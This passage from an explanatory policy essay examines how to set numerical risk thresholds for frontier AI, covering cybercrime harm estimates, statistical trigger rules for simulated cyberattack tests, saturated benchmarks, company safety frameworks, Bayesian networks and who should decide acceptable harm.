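and then estimate how much AI adds. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide this among ten kinds of attack. In their model, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year to take over large companies' networks for ransom. Half succeed, at $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion.

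They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would lead to 10% more of these attempts, and that 60% of the extra ones would succeed. That adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion if anyone can use the model through a public interface. To estimate the harm under other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply by a factor that depends on how skilled the attackers are:

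| Who can use the model | Factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare the results with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53. For the harm to fall below that figure, safeguards would have to reduce it to about 1.5% of what public access would cause.

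One of the few published safeguard figures shows how demanding this is. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the remaining 8.5% represented the harm that gets through, monitoring and account checks would have to stop more than four-fifths of it to reach 1.5%. But the share of test requests that get through doesn't measure the share of harm, because attackers can retry and some requests are far more dangerous than others.

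The factors in the table are guesses, which Anterola and colleagues call "uncited author priors". They also chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. The 60% success rate comes from ten runs of a simulated attack, but a step-by-step estimate elsewhere in the paper gives 8.4% for the same rate. The model also leaves out any benefit from AI used in defence.

Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one strong claim, that the harm from public access to such a model exceeds the $1 billion benchmark even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. That claim still depends on their assumption that AI increases the number of attempts by 2% to 20%, depending on the kind of attack. The comparison is also loose, as they acknowledge, because SB 53's $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from large numbers of small crimes.

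A more serious problem is that the harm model can't be used to set a capability threshold. By the same calculation, an AI model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, about 50 times the benchmark, so even a score of zero is too high. Anterola and colleagues instead base their trigger on the first time any AI model completed the whole attack, and say that this trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

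#### Biological risk

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to set a numerical threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts have to estimate how often they happen, how often they succeed and what they cost, whereas cybercrime provides data on all three. Nobody can check the experts' estimates against experience. No existing test covers the whole process from idea to attack while also being hard enough for current models and validated by several groups.

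They describe what a future trigger would require. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at the hardest stages, such as laboratory work, and the trigger would apply if the overall chance of success rose by more than a preset ratio, such as 2. Anthropic has measured similar ratios in small trials, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. It published no confidence intervals, so the true ratio for Opus 4.5 could easily be above 2. Declining to set a number seems right when the best available measurement can't establish whether a model is above or below it.

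### A trigger that any success sets off

The Last Ones is a simulated cyberattack in which a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company network. Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards when the lower confidence bound on a model's completion rate is above zero. Developers would have to fix the number of runs in advance and allow 100 million tokens for each. Anterola and colleagues use the lower bound to keep the decision from depending on "a single noisy draw".

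Adding safeguards whenever the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is above zero provides no protection against a chance result, because it is the same as adding them after one success. The bound is the success rate below which a result at least as high as the observed one would be very unlikely, usually with a probability under 2.5%. Since a success is impossible if the true rate is zero, any success puts the bound above zero, however many runs fail. One success in ten runs gives a lower bound of 0.25%.

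The simpler rule may still be reasonable, since one completed attack proves the model can do it. But whether a model sets off the trigger depends partly on the number of runs. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs and a 92% chance in 50. A developer who wanted to avoid the trigger would therefore choose a small number of runs.

Anterola and colleagues prefer a trigger at zero because a limit such as 5% would need defending. However, the number of runs sets a limit anyway, and whoever chooses that number does not have to explain the choice. With ten runs, a model has an even chance of setting off the trigger if its true rate is about 7%, and with 100 runs, if its true rate is about 0.7%.

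A positive limit, such as 5%, would make the choice explicit, and it could be applied in two ways. Developers could have to add safeguards only if the lower bound exceeds 5%, which protects them from having to act on a chance success. With ten runs, this rule requires at least three successes, so Mythos Preview, which completed the attack six times, would have set off the trigger, but GPT-5.5, which completed it twice, would not have. Alternatively, developers could have to add safeguards unless the upper bound is below 5%. They would need about 60 runs without a success to show this, which protects the public from tests that are too short to reveal a danger. If missing a danger would be much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, the upper bound is the better choice.

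### When a test becomes too easy

A threshold also needs a test that can still distinguish between models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test built by AISI. AISI then developed harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reported that both models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity test in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

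AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with them. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even with these caveats, the test is no longer useful for comparing models, because one much better at hacking than GPT-6.2 Astra can't score higher than 12 out of 12. A law that required extra safeguards for any model that solved Zero Energy would still apply to the right models, but the test wouldn't show which of them needed even stronger safeguards.

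A test with several levels of difficulty can last longer. The security company Irregular has one called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The models still have plenty of room to improve, but the challenges' difficulty labels are unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. A regulator who wanted to set a limit for each level would first have to check that the levels are in order of difficulty.

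Time and cost can also show differences between models after the success rate reaches 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to solve Zero Energy, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If a later model needed 20 minutes, the success rate would be the same, but attackers could target many more networks in the same time.

### Numbers in company frameworks

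Companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, contain few numbers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the research organisation SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

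None of the 12 companies expressed the tolerable risk as a combination of probability and severity, and none set a measurable minimum for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Eight scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues judged only what the companies had written. A company could have stricter internal limits, but outsiders can't hold it to them without having seen them.

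Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, list the exceptions they found:

- Magic, a coding company, counted a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.
- Meta counted the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find.
- xAI defined a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.
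- OpenAI's 2023 framework proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks, but the company later dropped the figure. Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

xAI's figure states how severe the harm would be but not how probable it may be. A company could accept a 1% chance of such an event or a one-in-a-million chance and be consistent with the definition. The figures from Magic and Meta are easier to apply, but neither company's threshold shows how much harm would follow from crossing it.

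### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues also object that existing thresholds are strict cut-offs without probabilities. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows how one quantity affects another. The initial probabilities come from experts and data, and the network updates all of them when new evidence arrives.

A network with only two quantities shows how this works. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model can write expert-quality phishing emails. People click on 12% of expert-quality emails and 4% of ordinary ones, so the expected click rate is 5.6%. The model then passes a test that 90% of expert-quality models pass, along with 15% of the others. The probability that it is expert-quality rises to

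(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 60%

and the expected click rate rises to 8.8%. A realistic network would include many more quantities, such as the number of attackers and the quality of email filters.

This would be better than a phrase like "meaningful uplift", because critics could see which probability they disagreed with and how much it mattered. But the method still needs a cut-off. A company either releases a model or doesn't, so someone has to decide whether an expected click rate of 8.8% is too high. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a single definitive threshold. When data are scarce, the result depends mostly on the experts' initial guesses, as it does in the harm model of Anterola and colleagues.

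### Limits that need no estimate of harm

Because harm is hard to estimate, companies and regulators often choose limits that don't require an estimate. Some use relative limits, such as requiring a new model to be no worse than the last one. But small declines can add up, and Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models with other AI systems can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI, prevents this.

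For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on a fixed trend. OpenAI's framework refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's refers to twice the normal rate, which Anterola and colleagues interpret as lasting a year. Three months at five times the normal rate gives a company a year of extra progress (4 × 3/12 = 1), as does a year at twice the rate. They therefore set the threshold at five times the trend for at least three months. By their calculation, Mythos Preview reached only 2.7 times the trend.

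That calculation shows that two companies' limits are roughly equivalent, which is useful for a common rule. Both limits could still be too high to be safe.

Requiring "state of the art" safeguards, as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard does, is another way to avoid estimating harm. The requirement becomes stricter as defences improve. But it is too lax when the whole industry is careless, and it can be too strict for a company whose product could do little damage. The British rule about disproportionate costs handles the second problem better. A company could argue that a filter costing $20,000 a year isn't worth having if it prevents $4,000 in thefts, but would have no good excuse for leaving it out if it prevents $400,000.

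Regulators can also start with a provisional limit and revise it on a schedule. This lets them act before the evidence is complete and use what they learn from incidents. If each review can relax the limit as well as tighten it, this also answers part of Herley's objection that security requirements only grow. But the schedule has to match the speed of change. Less than eight months passed between the first completion of The Last Ones and AISI's report on Zero Energy, so an annual review could have missed both. A regulator could also require a review of any test as soon as a model passes it in more than, say, 80% of runs.

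### Stopping just inside the limit

Any fixed limit encourages people to stop just inside it. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that unusually many French companies have just under 50 employees, the number at which several additional labour rules begin to apply. Similarly, if the limit for an agent's attack success rate is 1%, a developer whose agent has a rate of 0.9% has little reason to lower that rate.

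A single limit gives companies little reason to do better than it requires. This matters most when the limit is a compromise rather than a level at which the harm becomes negligible. If regulators accept 1% because nobody can yet do better, they presumably want companies to reach 0.5% when they can. Setting several levels, with lighter duties for agents that do better, would help. Publishing the scores would also help, because customers could then reward companies that do better than the minimum requirement.

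Goodhart's law applies to risk estimates as well as test scores. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may produce artificially low estimates to stay below a risk threshold, and uncertainty makes this easy. If a company multiplies five probabilities and lowers each one by 20%, its estimate of the risk falls by two-thirds, though no single figure looks unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, bringing in outsiders, or having the regulator make its own estimate.

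### Who decides

The company that sells the email agent chose to tolerate $5,000 a year in thefts of other people's money. Its customers could agree to that figure in a contract, but the suppliers whose payments are stolen have not agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits on harm to others.

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed for the OECD and GovAI also opposed letting AI companies alone set thresholds, rating the idea −1.43 on average on the scale from −2 to 2. They rated letting companies set thresholds for now and governments later at −1.03. They also leaned against leaving the task to governments alone (−0.42) and generally preferred to involve several groups. They agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence the process.

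Respondents were less sure that thresholds should be numerical values or ranges. On that statement, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share of neutral answers for any of the 98 statements. Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey never asked whether thresholds were appropriate at all, and that its questions may have implied that they were.

Involving several groups works best if they do different jobs. Engineers and security researchers are the right people to estimate how many thefts a 1% success rate would lead to. They have no special authority to decide how many thefts suppliers should have to tolerate, and a government that leaves that decision to a technical committee is still making a political choice. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make such choices implicitly whenever they develop or release a system.
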